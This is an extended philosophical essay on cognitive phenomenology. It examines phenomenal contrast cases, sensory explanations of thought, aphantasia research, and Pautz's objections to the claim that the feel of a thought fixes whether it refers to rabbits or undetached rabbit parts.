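Seeing a rabbit does not determine whether a person is thinking about the whole animal or about something else in the same place, such as the sum of its parts. Horgan and Tienson hold that what it is like to think the thought determines this. Their view requires thought to have a non-sensory phenomenal character, called cognitive phenomenology. Many arguments for cognitive phenomenology rely on phenomenal contrast.

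A contrast argument compares two experiences that are alike in everything sensory but differ in what the person understands. If the experiences still differ in what they are like, proponents attribute the difference to the thought, because nothing else seems left to explain it. A critic can deny that the experiences differ, or point to a sensory difference that proponents overlooked.

### The contrast cases

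In 1994 Galen Strawson imagined two people listening to the news in French, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. The same sounds reach both, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them. One person can also go through both conditions. Horgan and Tienson ask their readers to hear "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" first as mere repetition and then as an English sentence. (To dog someone is to follow them closely, so the sentence means that dogs whom other dogs follow also follow dogs.)

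In these cases a person either understands the words or does not. Horgan and Tienson also use ambiguous sentences, which a person can understand in two ways. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about going to see one's relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The imagined sound of the words can be the same for both meanings, yet Horgan and Tienson find that the experience changes with the meaning. In Uriah Kriegel's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two languages share all their sounds and spellings. The same passage is a report of a distant war in one language and a children's bedtime story in the other, so speakers of the two languages would presumably have very different experiences on hearing it.

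Elijah Chudnoff asks readers to compare seeing an array of dots with seeing the same array as part of a mathematical proof. A square of sixteen dots could illustrate the difference. Someone might first see only a square, and then notice that it consists of one corner dot and L-shaped layers of three, five and seven dots, which explains why 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is a square number.

Angela Mendelovici tries to hold both pictures and words constant. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, but both look like circles. A regular chiliagon measuring ten centimetres from centre to corner differs from a true circle by at most about half a thousandth of a millimetre. Mendelovici imagines a woman who wrongly uses "megagon" for thousand-sided figures. She looks at a chiliagon and thinks "That's a megagon", while you look at a megagon and think the same words. Any difference between her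 experience and yours would probably come from what each of you is thinking. But neither of you has the other's experience, so neither can compare the two. A person who misused the word for years and then learned its meaning could compare them only from memory.

### Three conclusions

The weakest conclusion to draw from these cases is that thought has some phenomenal character of its own. A stronger one is that this character differs whenever the content of the thought differs. The strongest is the determination thesis, which says that the phenomenal character makes the content what it is. Pitt (2008), in *Intentional psychologism*, finds a similar series of claims in Siewert, Horgan and Tienson, and his own earlier work.

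Strawson's example of the listeners supports only the conclusion that thought has some phenomenal character of its own. The French speaker might have a general feeling of following the newsreader that is the same during the weather forecast as during a report on a strike. The examples of the sentence about dogs and Chudnoff's dots have the same limitation, since they also compare grasping something with failing to grasp it.

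Ambiguous sentences support a stronger conclusion, because a general feeling of understanding would stay the same when the meaning changed. If the experience does change, at least some differences in content come with a difference in phenomenal character. The examples don't establish that all differences in content do, because they are few and the two meanings in each are very different. Mendelovici's polygon example involves two very similar thoughts, so it would be better evidence if someone could establish that they feel different.

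No contrast case establishes the determination thesis because, as in Gertler's objection to Siewert, the change in meaning may produce the change in experience. Pitt therefore has a separate argument, based on self-knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* sets it out. Pitt argues that people can know without inference which thought they are having, and that they could not do this unless each thought had a phenomenal character that identified it as that thought. He concludes that each thought has such a character.

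As the encyclopedia notes, the argument assumes that introspection makes people directly aware of their mental states and their contents, which many philosophers deny. A follower of Quine can also reply, as to Searle, that someone whose word "rabbit" referred to a rabbit's tailless part would report the thought in the same words.

### The sensory explanation

Some philosophers hold that all phenomenal character is sensory, among them Jesse Prinz, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, and Michael Tye and Briggs Wright. They can agree that understanding a sentence changes the experience of hearing it, because understanding changes what people hear, imagine and feel.

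Prinz describes several such changes in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010). People who learn that the Swahili word "ng'ombe" means cow will probably picture a cow. Once they know that "habari gani" is a question, they will repeat it to themselves with a rising pitch. Hearing the same question in English, "How are things going?", also brings possible replies to mind. Meaning affects emotions too, so a listener who hears "I'm very hot" may feel annoyed at the speaker's vanity or concerned that the room is too warm.

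These changes explain some of the contrast cases well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research in phonetics has found that speech sounds different to people who know the language, partly because they attend differently to its sounds and rhythm. Strawson's two listeners therefore already differ in their auditory experience. Hearing the sentence about dogs as a sentence involves grouping its words, and seeing the L-shaped layers involves grouping the dots, which is part of how vision works. Carruthers and Veillet similarly suggest that expert birdwatchers' knowledge may simply lead them to attend to features of a sparrow that a novice misses.

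Ambiguous sentences are harder to explain in this way. "I am going to the bank" has the same grammar and rhythm whether the bank holds money or borders a river, and a listener need not picture either one. The encyclopedia concludes that if the two experiences do differ, the difference is hard to explain as sensory, though a critic can still deny that they differ. But readers who try the example on themselves switch the meaning deliberately, which is when an image of a river is most likely to come to mind. So even though a listener need not have such an image, the readers who notice a contrast may still have one.

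Horgan and Tienson reply that people often think consciously without words. Someone talking philosophy in a workshop may reach for a tool out of sight, and there is something it is like to think that the tool is in that cabinet. Siewert gives the example of being asked "Did you bring the book?" and instantly realising which book the speaker means. Tye and Wright say they find less than this when they observe such moments in themselves.

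*Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* objects that causing a sensory image is not enough to make a thought conscious, because the thought that grass is green might cause an image of a lawn without itself becoming conscious. Carruthers replies in a comment on Prinz's essay. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning, decision and report. He thinks people hear meanings as well as sounds, but only in the sense that the meanings become available to them. On his view, what it is like to hear a sentence depends only on its sensory side.

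Prinz also argues that the sensory theory is simpler, since everyone accepts that sensory experience exists and nobody has found an uncontroversial case of non-sensory experience. He adds that we can imagine a deep blue filling the whole visual field and nothing else, but cannot seem to think that the economy is in decline without words or images. In *The Quality of Thought*, Pitt (2024) suggests that the experience of thinking is faint and brief, and that inner speech distracts us from it, much as people in a noisy office stop noticing the air conditioner. This could explain why some philosophers don't find such an experience when they introspect, but it fits poorly with Horgan and Tienson's claim that you cannot miss the phenomenal character of thought if you pay attention.

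Tye and Wright also argue, inspired by Peter Geach, that conceptual thought is not part of the stream of experience, because of the way it occurs in time. Siewert replies in *On needing time to think* that the considerations that seem to support the argument's crucial premises undermine its other assumptions.

Another strategy is to vary the sounds and keep the meaning fixed. Sacchi, whose argument Pitt reports, imagines someone fluent in English and Italian who hears "A cat is on the mat" and then "Un gatto è sul tappeto". The sentences sound nothing alike, so whatever the two experiences have in common is not auditory. Pitt finds this as persuasive as the contrast cases, but admits that a critic could say the experiences share only a general feeling of understanding, or an absence of bewilderment.

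### The same thought with a different feel

Robert Wilson, who also criticised Loar's example of the isolated brain, tried Horgan and Tienson's method on himself. He had the thought that George Bush was president of the United States, and it came with sounds and pictures of a speech on CNN. He took a short break, doodled, walked around the room and had the same thought again. This time he noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like.

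If Wilson is right, thoughts with the same content do not always have the same phenomenal character. A defender of the determination thesis can accept this, since the thesis allows thoughts with different phenomenal characters to have the same content. Horgan and Tienson could also say that only the imagery changed, and that the cognitive phenomenology was the same both times. Neither reply works if the later thought was conscious but had no phenomenal character. Its content would then have come from something else, perhaps its connections with other experiences.

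Bailey and Richards describe two people who might have exactly similar images of a plate of meatloaf, while one believes that dinner will be meatloaf and the other believes that soy loaf is a healthy alternative. The content of a thought can therefore change while the image stays the same, which is the reverse of what happened with Wilson's images. If the sensory explanation is correct, the phenomenal character of thinking about dinner does not determine what the thought is about. Anyone who holds that phenomenal character fixes a thought's content needs evidence of phenomenal character that is not sensory.

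### Thoughts without words or images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has looked for thoughts without words or images by sampling people's experience at random moments. Participants carry a beeper during their daily lives, note what they were experiencing when it sounds, and later go through their notes with an interviewer. *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought* (Krempel, 2023) discusses a 2008 study of 30 people by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt. Participants reported an explicit thought without words or images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, in 22 per cent of samples, compared with 26 per cent for inner speech. Twenty-two of the 30 reported it at least once. Abigail, a participant in this line of research, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck, and said that no words or pictures came with the question.

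Tye and Wright suggest that the beep and the task of taking notes may mask images. Krempel replies that participants readily reported images and inner speech on other occasions, and that one of them reported inner speech and an unsymbolized thought in the same sample. Carruthers suggests that Abigail had asked herself the question in words just before the beep, and that when it sounded she had only a belief about what she had been wondering. Krempel points out that this belief would itself be a reportable thought without images. This reply is good, but it shows only that such thoughts can be access-conscious, which is Krempel's main conclusion. The evidence that there is something it is like to have them comes from the participants' own descriptions, usually given the next day.

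People with aphantasia have little or no ability to form mental images. According to estimates that Krempel cites, about 0.8 per cent of people have no visual imagery, and 34 per cent of aphantasics in one study reported no imagery in any of the senses. Lennon, in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, uses their case to argue against the sensory explanation:

1. Aphantasics have some thoughts without any accompanying sensory state that could plausibly make up the experience of thinking them.
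2. These thoughts are phenomenally conscious.
3. So some phenomenally conscious thoughts have a character that is not sensory.

Lennon supports the first premise with studies in which most aphantasics said they relied on knowledge or memory instead of a mental picture when asked to count the windows in their home. Other experiments depend less on what people say about themselves. When one eye is shown a red pattern and the other a green one, people usually see one pattern at a time, and imagining the red one beforehand makes them more likely to see that one. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found no such effect in aphantasics. In another study, aphantasics had weaker physical fear responses than other people when reading frightening stories, but similar responses when looking at frightening pictures.

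These results make it hard to dismiss aphantasia as a mistake people make about their own minds, but they concern only visual imagery. Krempel acknowledges that researchers have yet to test aphantasics' auditory imagery and inner speech as objectively. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, Phillips proposes that many aphantasics keep their spatial imagery, which might supply the sensory accompaniment that Lennon thinks is missing. In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues argue that aphantasics have images that are not conscious. That would not help Lennon's opponents, since an unconscious image cannot make a thought feel like something. A more serious problem for Lennon's argument is that aphantasics still have emotions, bodily feelings and a sense of effort. These are sensory in the broad sense, and nobody has shown that they are absent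 when an aphantasic thinks.

Lennon relies on posts in an online forum for the second premise. One person describes feeling thoughts "in a more abstract way", and another describes an occasional thought "zipping through" that is neither seen nor heard. Lennon reasonably takes such descriptions at face value unless there is evidence against them, and they give some support to the view that thought has a phenomenal character of its own. Lennon also infers that thoughts with different contents feel different. For example, thinking "if I do A then B will happen" would feel different from thinking "I will do A and B will happen". But the person whose post is the source of this example mentions only the first thought and does not compare it with anything.

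Lennon tentatively suggests that philosophers who deny cognitive phenomenology may have unusually vivid imagery, while those who defend it may think in images less often. If so, introspection may be a poor guide to how people in general think, even when each philosopher describes their own experience accurately.

### Why the cases do not reach the rabbit

Even if the ambiguous sentences reveal a difference in experience that is not sensory, their two readings also differ in other ways. The readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" differ in grammar, which determines who visits whom. They can also differ in truth, since a person can enjoy going to see relatives but dread having them to stay. The two readings of "I am going to the bank" have the same grammar but different truth conditions, because someone going to the river may not be going to a financial institution. A war report and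 a bedtime story have little in common, and a polygon with a thousand sides cannot also have a million. In each case, a person who switches from one content to the other also changes what they would infer, what they would expect and what would prove them wrong. A difference in experience might reflect any of these changes.

"There's a rabbit" and "There's an undetached rabbit part" are true in exactly the same circumstances, and the function that maps each rabbit to its tailless part also preserves grammar and inference. If people notice a contrast in the ambiguous sentences because they sense a change in what would make the words true or in what follows from them, there is no such change to notice between the rabbit readings. The contrast cases therefore don't show whether experience ever responds to a difference in reference alone. Bailey and Richards grant for the sake of argument that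 thinking of tails feels different from thinking of subsets of tails, but they find the claim less convincing for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts.

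## Whether thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of an undetached rabbit part

Graham, Horgan and Tienson claim that people can feel a kind of difference that the contrast cases do not test. In a 2007 passage that Pautz quotes, they say that "the what-it's-like of thinking 'Lo, a rabbit'" differs from that of thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". They use this claim to argue that only cognitive phenomenology can settle what people are thinking about.

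### The determinacy argument

Pautz reconstructs their argument in roughly these steps:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
2. The physical facts cannot fix what people believe and mean.
3. If the physical facts cannot fix it, only cognitive phenomenology can.
4. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what people believe and mean.

The physical facts include behaviour, the workings of the brain and causal links to the surroundings. The argument proceeds by elimination, so it does not explain how an experience fixes one content. Horgan and Graham call a detailed account of this "an agenda item for the future".

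A critic of the first premise might accept that simple perceptual beliefs have determinate contents but deny that beliefs about electrons or numbers do. Horgan and Graham reply that it is just obvious that content in general is determinate.

Pautz challenges the second premise, arguing that philosophers have proposed many physical answers to Quine, and that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute each one nor explain why all of them must fail. Pitt comes closer to a general explanation. He argues that biological function does no better than causation at distinguishing rabbits from their undetached parts. In his view, evolution could not have selected a brain mechanism for responding to rabbits but not to their undetached parts, because every encounter with one was an encounter with the other.

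This is a good objection to theories that rely only on causation and selection, but other theories also appeal to a thinker's inferences. Pitt replies that the inferences people draw with a concept depend on its content, not the other way round, though he presents this as an intuition. Pautz himself thinks attempts to reduce content to physical relations have stagnated. He objects that the second premise lacks support, but he doesn't claim it is clearly false.

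The third premise leaves out at least two possibilities. One is primitivism, the view that having a thought with a certain content is a basic fact that nothing else explains. On this view, which philosophers associate with Franz Brentano, thoughts can have determinate content without cognitive phenomenology. Horgan and his co-authors could object that primitivism explains nothing, but Pautz thinks that they are primitivists too, for reasons related to physicalism.

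The other possibility is that sensory experience makes content determinate. On Pautz's own theory, phenomenal functionalism, people have the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation assigns to them, given their sensory experiences and dispositions. Suppose Karl sees something round and reaches for it. His behaviour would also make sense if he wanted a saucer of mud and believed one was in front of him. But his experience gives him evidence of a round thing, not of mud, so the best interpretation is that he believes something round is there.

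Horgan and Graham reply that sensory experience cannot make our thoughts as determinate as they are. Pautz answers that they would have to show that people with the same sensory lives and dispositions, but without cognitive phenomenology, would have much less determinate thoughts. Rabbits are a harder case for Pautz than saucers of mud, because someone watching a rabbit has equally good evidence that its undetached parts are there. Pautz appeals to the watcher's attention to the whole animal, but this rules out reference to an ear more easily than reference to the sum of the rabbit's parts.

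### What the difference could consist in

Anyone who thinks "There's a rabbit" and then "There's a collection of undetached rabbit parts" will probably notice some difference. The words alone explain part of it. The second sentence is longer and sounds different in the inner voice, and it may take effort to follow or seem faintly comic. These differences are all sensory phenomenology in the broad sense.

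Horgan and Tienson (2002) anticipate the objection that thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of an undetached rabbit part only because the imagined words sound different. They give examples of wordless thoughts, but these do not answer the objection, because they never compare a wordless thought about a rabbit with one about its parts. They also reply that the difference belongs to the words as the thinker understands them. Even if we always thought in words, they argue, we would experience those words as having a meaning. A critic can agree that understanding changes experience but doubt that it makes these two thoughts feel different.

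Mental images and attention could also explain the difference. The word "part" may bring to mind an ear, or lead someone looking at a rabbit to focus on its foot. Bailey and Richards note that fleeting images, inner words and emotional associations vary among people thinking about rabbits, so none of these is a good candidate for what it is like to think of a rabbit as such.

The two phrases also prepare a thinker for different inferences. Someone who has just thought "undetached rabbit part" may be ready to ask which part it is and to expect other parts nearby. This readiness may have no phenomenal character. If it has one, that character reflects how the thinker uses the thought, and the rival interpretations of "rabbit" that are hardest to rule out leave that use unchanged.

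Defenders of the argument therefore need a further difference in experience. We can call the phenomenal character that a thought has beyond anything sensory its *cognitive feel*. Horgan and Tienson try to isolate it by keeping the content fixed and changing the attitude. They say that someone who stops thinking that rabbits have tails and starts wondering whether they do will notice that what it is like to have that content in mind stays the same. But the words "rabbits have tails" and any images can also stay the same, so this exercise does not isolate a cognitive feel.

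In Pitt's example, people can distinguish being triangular from being trilateral, or three-sided, in conscious thought, even though every figure with one property has the other. This is a good reason to think that contents can differ even when they apply to the same things. But it does not isolate a cognitive feel, because someone thinking of angles may picture corners and reason differently from someone thinking of sides. Also, "triangular" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures, whereas "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply to different things.

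A fair comparison would hold the words, images, attention, emotions and inferences fixed and vary only what the thought is about. Comparing the English phrases "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" cannot do this, because the second contains the word "rabbit", and people who understand it think of rabbits in order to think of their parts. Quine's rival hypothesis instead concerns a single familiar word that refers to the parts directly.

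Suppose someone coined the word "rab" for undetached rabbit parts and used it until it came naturally. The word would be as short and familiar as "rabbit", but it would apply to ears, so its user would draw different inferences unless they adjusted other words to compensate. The ideal comparison would be between two speakers who use the same word, picture the same things and draw the same inferences, but one refers to rabbits and the other to something else.

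These two speakers cannot find out by introspection whether their experiences would differ, because neither has the other's experience. Someone who learned both languages could switch between them and compare, but they would need some way of knowing which language they were using, such as an image or a remembered instruction, and that would be another difference between the two conditions.

Pitt also argues that if we could not tell the content *rabbit* from the content *rabbit stage*, indeterminacy would not seem like a problem to us. We clearly can tell them apart, but an interpretation that reassigns both expressions preserves the difference, and the same objection applies to Searle's similar claim.

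The thoughts that people express with the two English phrases almost certainly feel different in some way, but nobody has shown that any of this difference depends on the referent alone. Pautz doubts that cognitive feels exist at all. In his example, a friend says "Let's go to the bar later", and you picture the local bar and ask what time. His test is to imagine the same sounds, images, emotions and dispositions without any cognitive feels. Pautz argues that if these feels were a separate kind of experience, this should be as easy as imagining that you could see but not hear, but he finds that he cannot do it.

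Strawson suggested to Pautz that he would simply be very bored. Pautz replies that someone with all the same sensations and dispositions would not be bored, and that boredom would be only one difference, when a whole range of experiences should be missing. Horgan reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he can conceive of people who lack only cognitive phenomenology. He thinks their experience would differ from ours, and concludes that we have cognitive phenomenology. The test does not settle the matter because philosophers disagree about what they can imagine.

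### What the determination thesis adds

Suppose these feels do exist. Pautz calls the one that goes with thinking of a rabbit *R* and the one that goes with thinking of an undetached rabbit part *U*. The determination thesis requires at least some such feels to come with one particular content in every possible situation, including those with different laws of nature.

Horgan and Tienson claim that changing a thought's content changes its phenomenal character. If this holds between any two possible thinkers, then thoughts with the same phenomenal character have the same content, whoever thinks them. But introspection can at best show that the claim holds among one person's thoughts.

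*Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* identifies a similar gap in what Horgan and Tienson say about perception. They argue that an experience of red always has some content, because the red always appears as a property of an object. But this leaves open that the same dark red sensation could belong to an experience of a dark red surface in one case and of a light red surface in dim light in another. Showing that the experience has one particular content requires a further argument.

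Loar, David Bourget and Mendelovici base content on experience, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that thoughts have too little phenomenal character to account for all the contents we attribute to them.

### Elmer with the feels exchanged

Pautz tests these claims on an imaginary man called Elmer. He varies only Elmer's cognitive feels and keeps all the sensory and functional facts the same. The functional facts include what causes Elmer's inner states, how he uses his words, and what he is disposed to infer and do.

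| Case | Sensory and functional facts | Cognitive feel when Elmer says "There's a rabbit" | What he is thinking, according to Graham, Horgan and Tienson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | as they actually are | R | that there is a rabbit |
| Exchanged | the same | U | that there is an undetached rabbit part |
| Absent | the same | none | something indeterminate between the two |

In the exchanged case, R and U are swapped throughout Elmer's life. If U necessitates a thought about a rabbit part, Elmer is thinking about a part whenever he says "There's a rabbit". Pautz finds this absurd, because Elmer looks at the whole animal, uses the word exactly as he does in the original case, and insists that he is thinking about the rabbit and not just a part of it.

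Elmer's insistence is weak evidence, because the exchange would also affect what he means by "rabbit" when he insists. His other behaviour is harder to explain away. When Elmer sees two rabbits and says "There are exactly two rabbits", he is presumably thinking, falsely, that there are exactly two undetached rabbit parts. A defender could imagine a more thorough exchange that also changed how his thoughts about number and sameness feel, making those thoughts true. Even then, nothing Elmer sees, says or does would reveal what he was thinking about.

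Pautz also describes a more extreme swap. If feels can vary independently of everything else, Elmer could have the feel of thinking about a spaceship whenever he saw a rabbit and said "There's a rabbit". If the determination thesis is true, he would then believe there was a spaceship, and nobody could ever find out.

Two further cases do not depend on contents as closely matched as Quine's. In the first, Charlie has the feel that supposedly necessitates believing there is a picture on the wall behind him. But the sentence in his head is about a clock, he is disposed to imagine a clock, and he would turn to look at the wall if someone asked him the time. In the second, a baby who cannot count briefly has the feel of thinking that two plus two equals four. Pautz concludes that Charlie does not believe there is a picture behind him and that the baby has no beliefs about addition. These cases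 are more persuasive than the exchange of R and U, because even someone who accepts Quine's argument can agree that thinking about addition requires some relevant abilities.

### Whether the exchange is possible

Defenders can reply that such cases are impossible. Siewert says this about a case like the baby's because he is a holist, denying that a person can have one cognitive feel in isolation. A defender could extend holism to Elmer by saying that U cannot occur in someone who does everything Elmer does with the word "rabbit". Pautz questions this because, if cognitive feels are distinct from all sensory experience, they should combine freely with it, as any sound can accompany any sight.

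In one place, Horgan and Tienson add the condition that a feel determines a content only in someone with a rich enough network of other experiences and thoughts. Pautz replies that Charlie and the baby both have many other experiences and thoughts. The condition would therefore have to require the right ones, and a defender would have to explain why those are the right ones.

One possible explanation is that each feel is a functional state. Having R would then consist partly in having the abilities that go with thinking about rabbits, so R could not occur without them. This would rule out the exchange, but it would also make the theory a version of functionalism about content, which Horgan and his co-authors reject.

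Pautz suggests a better reply on their behalf. Chris Swoyer holds that properties such as mass and charge are distinct from the ways things with those properties are disposed to behave, but necessarily connected with them. Similarly, R might be distinct from Elmer's abilities and sensory experiences but unable to occur without suitable ones.

Pautz objects that this reply adds many necessary connections that nothing explains, and that these connections would have to be vague. For example, it is unclear whether the feel of believing that there is a picture behind you requires a disposition to imagine a picture, or how strong that disposition would have to be. These objections make the view less attractive, but they do not show that it is false.

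The reply also weakens the determinacy argument. To rule out the exchange, a defender must say that nobody with Elmer's sensory experiences and dispositions could have U when saying "There's a rabbit". If Elmer can think determinately of a rabbit part only by having U, then those experiences and dispositions already exclude that thought. The defender can answer that they exclude it only by excluding U, so the feel still explains what Elmer is thinking. That answer is consistent, but the argument from elimination no longer supports it, because that argument depended on the claim that nothing except the feel could exclude the rival contents.

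Another way to save the determination thesis is to accept all these cases but say that the feel determines some more basic content that Charlie shares with people who believe there is a picture behind them. We could not express this content with ordinary words such as "picture". Pautz replies that unless defenders of this view can at least indicate what the content is, there is no reason to believe in it. Such content would also do little to help with Quine's puzzle, which concerns the ordinary word "rabbit".

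### Elmer without cognitive feels

In the absent case, nobody in Elmer's population has any cognitive feels, but all the sensory and functional facts are the same as ours. The determination thesis has no implications for this case, because it is only the claim that certain feels are sufficient for a content, not that they are necessary. The third premise of the determinacy argument is that only cognitive phenomenology can make content determinate. If that premise is true, it must be indeterminate whether this Elmer's beliefs are about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, though he may still have beliefs of some kind.

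Pautz imagines Elmer out hunting. Elmer sees a rabbit, attends to the whole animal, feels hungry and pictures eating it for dinner. If someone explains Quine's argument to him, he insists that his beliefs and desires are about rabbits. Pautz says that all the first-person and third-person evidence suggests that Elmer's thoughts are as determinate as ours.

Defenders can deny that this Elmer has the same first-person evidence as we do, because we have cognitive feels and he does not. But Elmer's population includes counterparts of Horgan and Graham, who say just as confidently that the determinacy of content is obvious. On Horgan and Graham's own view, these counterparts are wrong. Pautz concludes that introspection is highly fallible on this point. The real Horgan and Graham could reply that their confidence comes from feels that their counterparts lack. But their counterparts would say the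 same, so a person's confidence in giving this reply cannot show that they have the feels.

If all phenomenal character is sensory, then there are no cognitive feels, and the absent case is the actual world. The second and third premises would then imply that nobody has ever had a determinate thought about rabbits, so anyone who accepted them would have to agree with Quine.

### From a feel to a referent

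Even if R necessitates a particular content, more is needed for a thought with that content to refer to an animal in a field. Pitt, who identifies the content of a thought with its phenomenal character, accepts that he must explain how this character helps determine what the thought refers to. Horgan and Tienson base their account on what they call grounding presuppositions. These are assumptions, built into a person's experience, about what sorts of things exist. In their view, a thought refers to whatever in the thinker's surroundings satisfies the relevant presuppositions.

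They illustrate this with cats. Suppose that on a distant planet, the small furry things that meow and drink milk are robots. A person there whose experience was just like yours would share your presuppositions about cats, but that person's thoughts would refer to the robots and yours to cats. Experience determines the conditions something must meet to be the referent, and the surroundings determine which things meet them.

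This can settle Quine's puzzle only if the presuppositions about rabbits distinguish whole animals from everything else in the same place. Horgan and Tienson allow that a thing can be the referent if it satisfies the presuppositions "near enough", and a rabbit without its tail comes very close to satisfying most of them. They could add that the referent is whatever satisfies them best. This would favour the whole rabbit if the presuppositions are determinately about whole rabbits, but whether experience can make them so is the original question.

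Bailey and Richards add that even if a certain content and a certain feel always occurred together, this would not show which explains the other. The determination thesis could therefore be true, and R could be a perfectly reliable sign that someone was thinking of a rabbit, even if something other than R made the thought about a rabbit.

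## Whether a physicalist can hold that experience adds determinacy

Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that the physical facts leave open what a word refers to, and that experience settles it. Together, these claims are inconsistent with the view, held by many philosophers, that the physical facts fix which experiences a person has.

### Three claims that conflict

Let P be a complete description of the physical facts, including people's brains, behaviour, surroundings and history. Let E be a complete description of the phenomenal facts, and let R be the statement that a certain speaker's word "rabbit" determinately refers to rabbits. The three claims are then:

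1. Openness: in some possible world, P is true and R is not.
2. Closure: in every possible world where P and E are both true, R is true.
3. Dependence: in every possible world where P is true, E is true.

In any world where P is true, E is true by dependence, and so R is true by closure. So there is no world where P is true and R is not, which contradicts openness. Any two of the three claims are consistent with each other.

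Dualists reject dependence. They can agree that the laws of nature link brain states to experiences, but they hold that the laws could have been different, so a world could match ours physically and lack our experiences. Quineans reject closure because they think nothing, including experience, settles the referent. Physicalists who believe in determinate reference have to reject openness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory of phenomenal intentionality implies dualism only when combined with the claim that the physical facts do not determine content. Graham, Horgan and Tienson accept both, and acknowledged in 2007 that their position might amount to dualism.

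A physicalist can reject openness without mentioning experience, for example by defending a causal theory of reference. It is harder to reject openness while holding that experience helps settle what words refer to.

### Pautz's dilemma

Pautz argues that physicalists cannot get additional determinacy from cognitive feels, the non-sensory phenomenal character that thoughts are supposed to have. If these feels are neural or functional properties, they are among the facts that other physicalists already accept. If they are primitive, meaning they do not reduce to such properties, brute principles must link each physical state to a feel with one particular content.

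The neural version identifies the feel of thinking that two plus two equals four with a pattern of brain activity. It fits Horgan and Pitt's view that phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the thinker. But it implies that the pattern alone, in any possible brain, makes its owner think about the number four. On this version, even a brain that had always floated in empty space would think about four if it had the pattern, despite having none of the causal or behavioural relations to things that physicalist theories use to explain thought.

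Pautz argues that no general rule maps firing rates to numbers, shapes or animals. He illustrates this with Kripke's puzzle about "plus", using versions of Kripke's invented function "quus" that match addition for every sum a person could compute and differ only for larger numbers. A defender of the neural version would have to say that a certain firing pattern simply corresponds to plus and not to quus. Some philosophers, including Kriegel, deny that thinking is a relation to an abstract content such as a proposition about numbers. Pautz replies that they still need a physical account of what makes a thought accurate or inaccurate about an actual scene.

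Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, adds a shorter argument against the neural version. The experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 equals 125 is by its nature true if and only if 68 plus 57 equals 125. A neuroscientist could describe any brain state fully without mentioning numbers, so Pautz infers that no brain state has this truth condition by its nature and that the experience is therefore distinct from the brain state. A physicalist can reply that a description in one vocabulary may leave out something essential to what it describes. If the experience is a brain state, that state has the truth condition by its nature, even though the vocabulary of neuroscience does not express it. The lack of a rule linking firing patterns to contents is a more serious problem.

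On the functional version, a feel is a state's causal role, including its connections with the thinker's surroundings. Lewis and Fodor each describe a functional property that they think makes a state the belief that there is a picture on the wall, and a physicalist could say that one of these properties is the feel of having that belief. This avoids the difficulty about the isolated brain, but it is a form of functionalism about content, which Horgan and his co-authors reject. It also has no advantage over Lewis's or Fodor's own theory, because a causal role that does not distinguish a rabbit from the sum of its undetached parts still does not do so when we call it a feel.

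The primitivist version comes in two forms. In one, a cognitive feel is a simple, unanalyzable property, as G. E. Moore thought goodness was. In the other, having the feel consists in standing in an unanalyzable relation of thinking to a certain content. Both forms need principles that specify which physical states go with which thoughts. A dualist can treat these principles as laws of nature, while a physicalist can treat them as necessary truths, so that no world could match ours physically and lack our thoughts. This makes the view formally compatible with dependence, but Pautz notes that it then differs from dualism only about what is possible, not about what exists.

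J. J. C. Smart complained in 1959 that principles linking brain states to sensations would not be integrated into the rest of science. Pautz thinks that adding principles for thoughts makes this problem much worse, because a vast number would be needed. They would also be arbitrary, since nothing about a firing pattern makes it more suitable for a thought about plus than for one about quus. And they would not explain why some thoughts are more determinate than others. The thought that 68 plus 57 equals 125 seems to have a precise content, unlike the thought that democracy is in trouble. Philip Goff suggested to Pautz that some brain states produce experiences with determinate contents and others produce experiences with indeterminate contents. Pautz replies that there must be a more illuminating explanation, such as that people's use of "democracy" fits several equally natural meanings.

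The complaint about the number of principles is not decisive, because a defender could propose principles for single concepts and a rule for combining them, rather than a principle for every thought. Pautz also accepts brute principles linking brain states with sensory experiences, and only hopes that a handful will be enough. The arbitrariness is harder to remove, because a principle that links a brain state to rabbits and not to the sums of their parts gives the answer that Quine's opponents want without explaining why it is correct.

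### Whether experience can show which physical facts matter

A physicalist can accept that experience adds no facts and still give it an important part in explaining reference. When physicists identified the heat of a gas with the motion of its molecules, they added no motion to the world, but they found out which of the gas's many properties expands a balloon or burns a hand. Identifying experience with a physical relation could be informative in the same way.

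A brain stands in countless relations to its surroundings, including causation, permuted counterparts of causation, and many slightly different kinds of tracking. (Roughly, a brain state tracks a property if it has the function of responding to it.) Putnam's defenders ask why any one of these relations, rather than another, should determine reference. A physicalist can answer that the relation that determines reference is the one that constitutes conscious awareness of things. Pautz's point that both sides believe in the same physical facts does not refute this answer, because the answer does not claim to add any.

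Kriegel develops this idea. According to Pautz, Kriegel is attracted to a higher-order tracking theory, on which a conscious state tracks something and the mind also tracks that state. The properties that experience tracks are response-dependent, meaning they are a thing's powers to produce certain responses in a subject. On this theory, experience is the source of all content and is also physical.

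The theory could easily become circular. Kriegel observes that explaining consciousness in terms of representation is incompatible with holding that representation depends on consciousness. To avoid the circularity, a tracking theorist has to describe tracking in causal and historical terms, without assuming that the states involved are already about anything. If that is possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia allows, then all content can come from experience while experience reduces to tracking.

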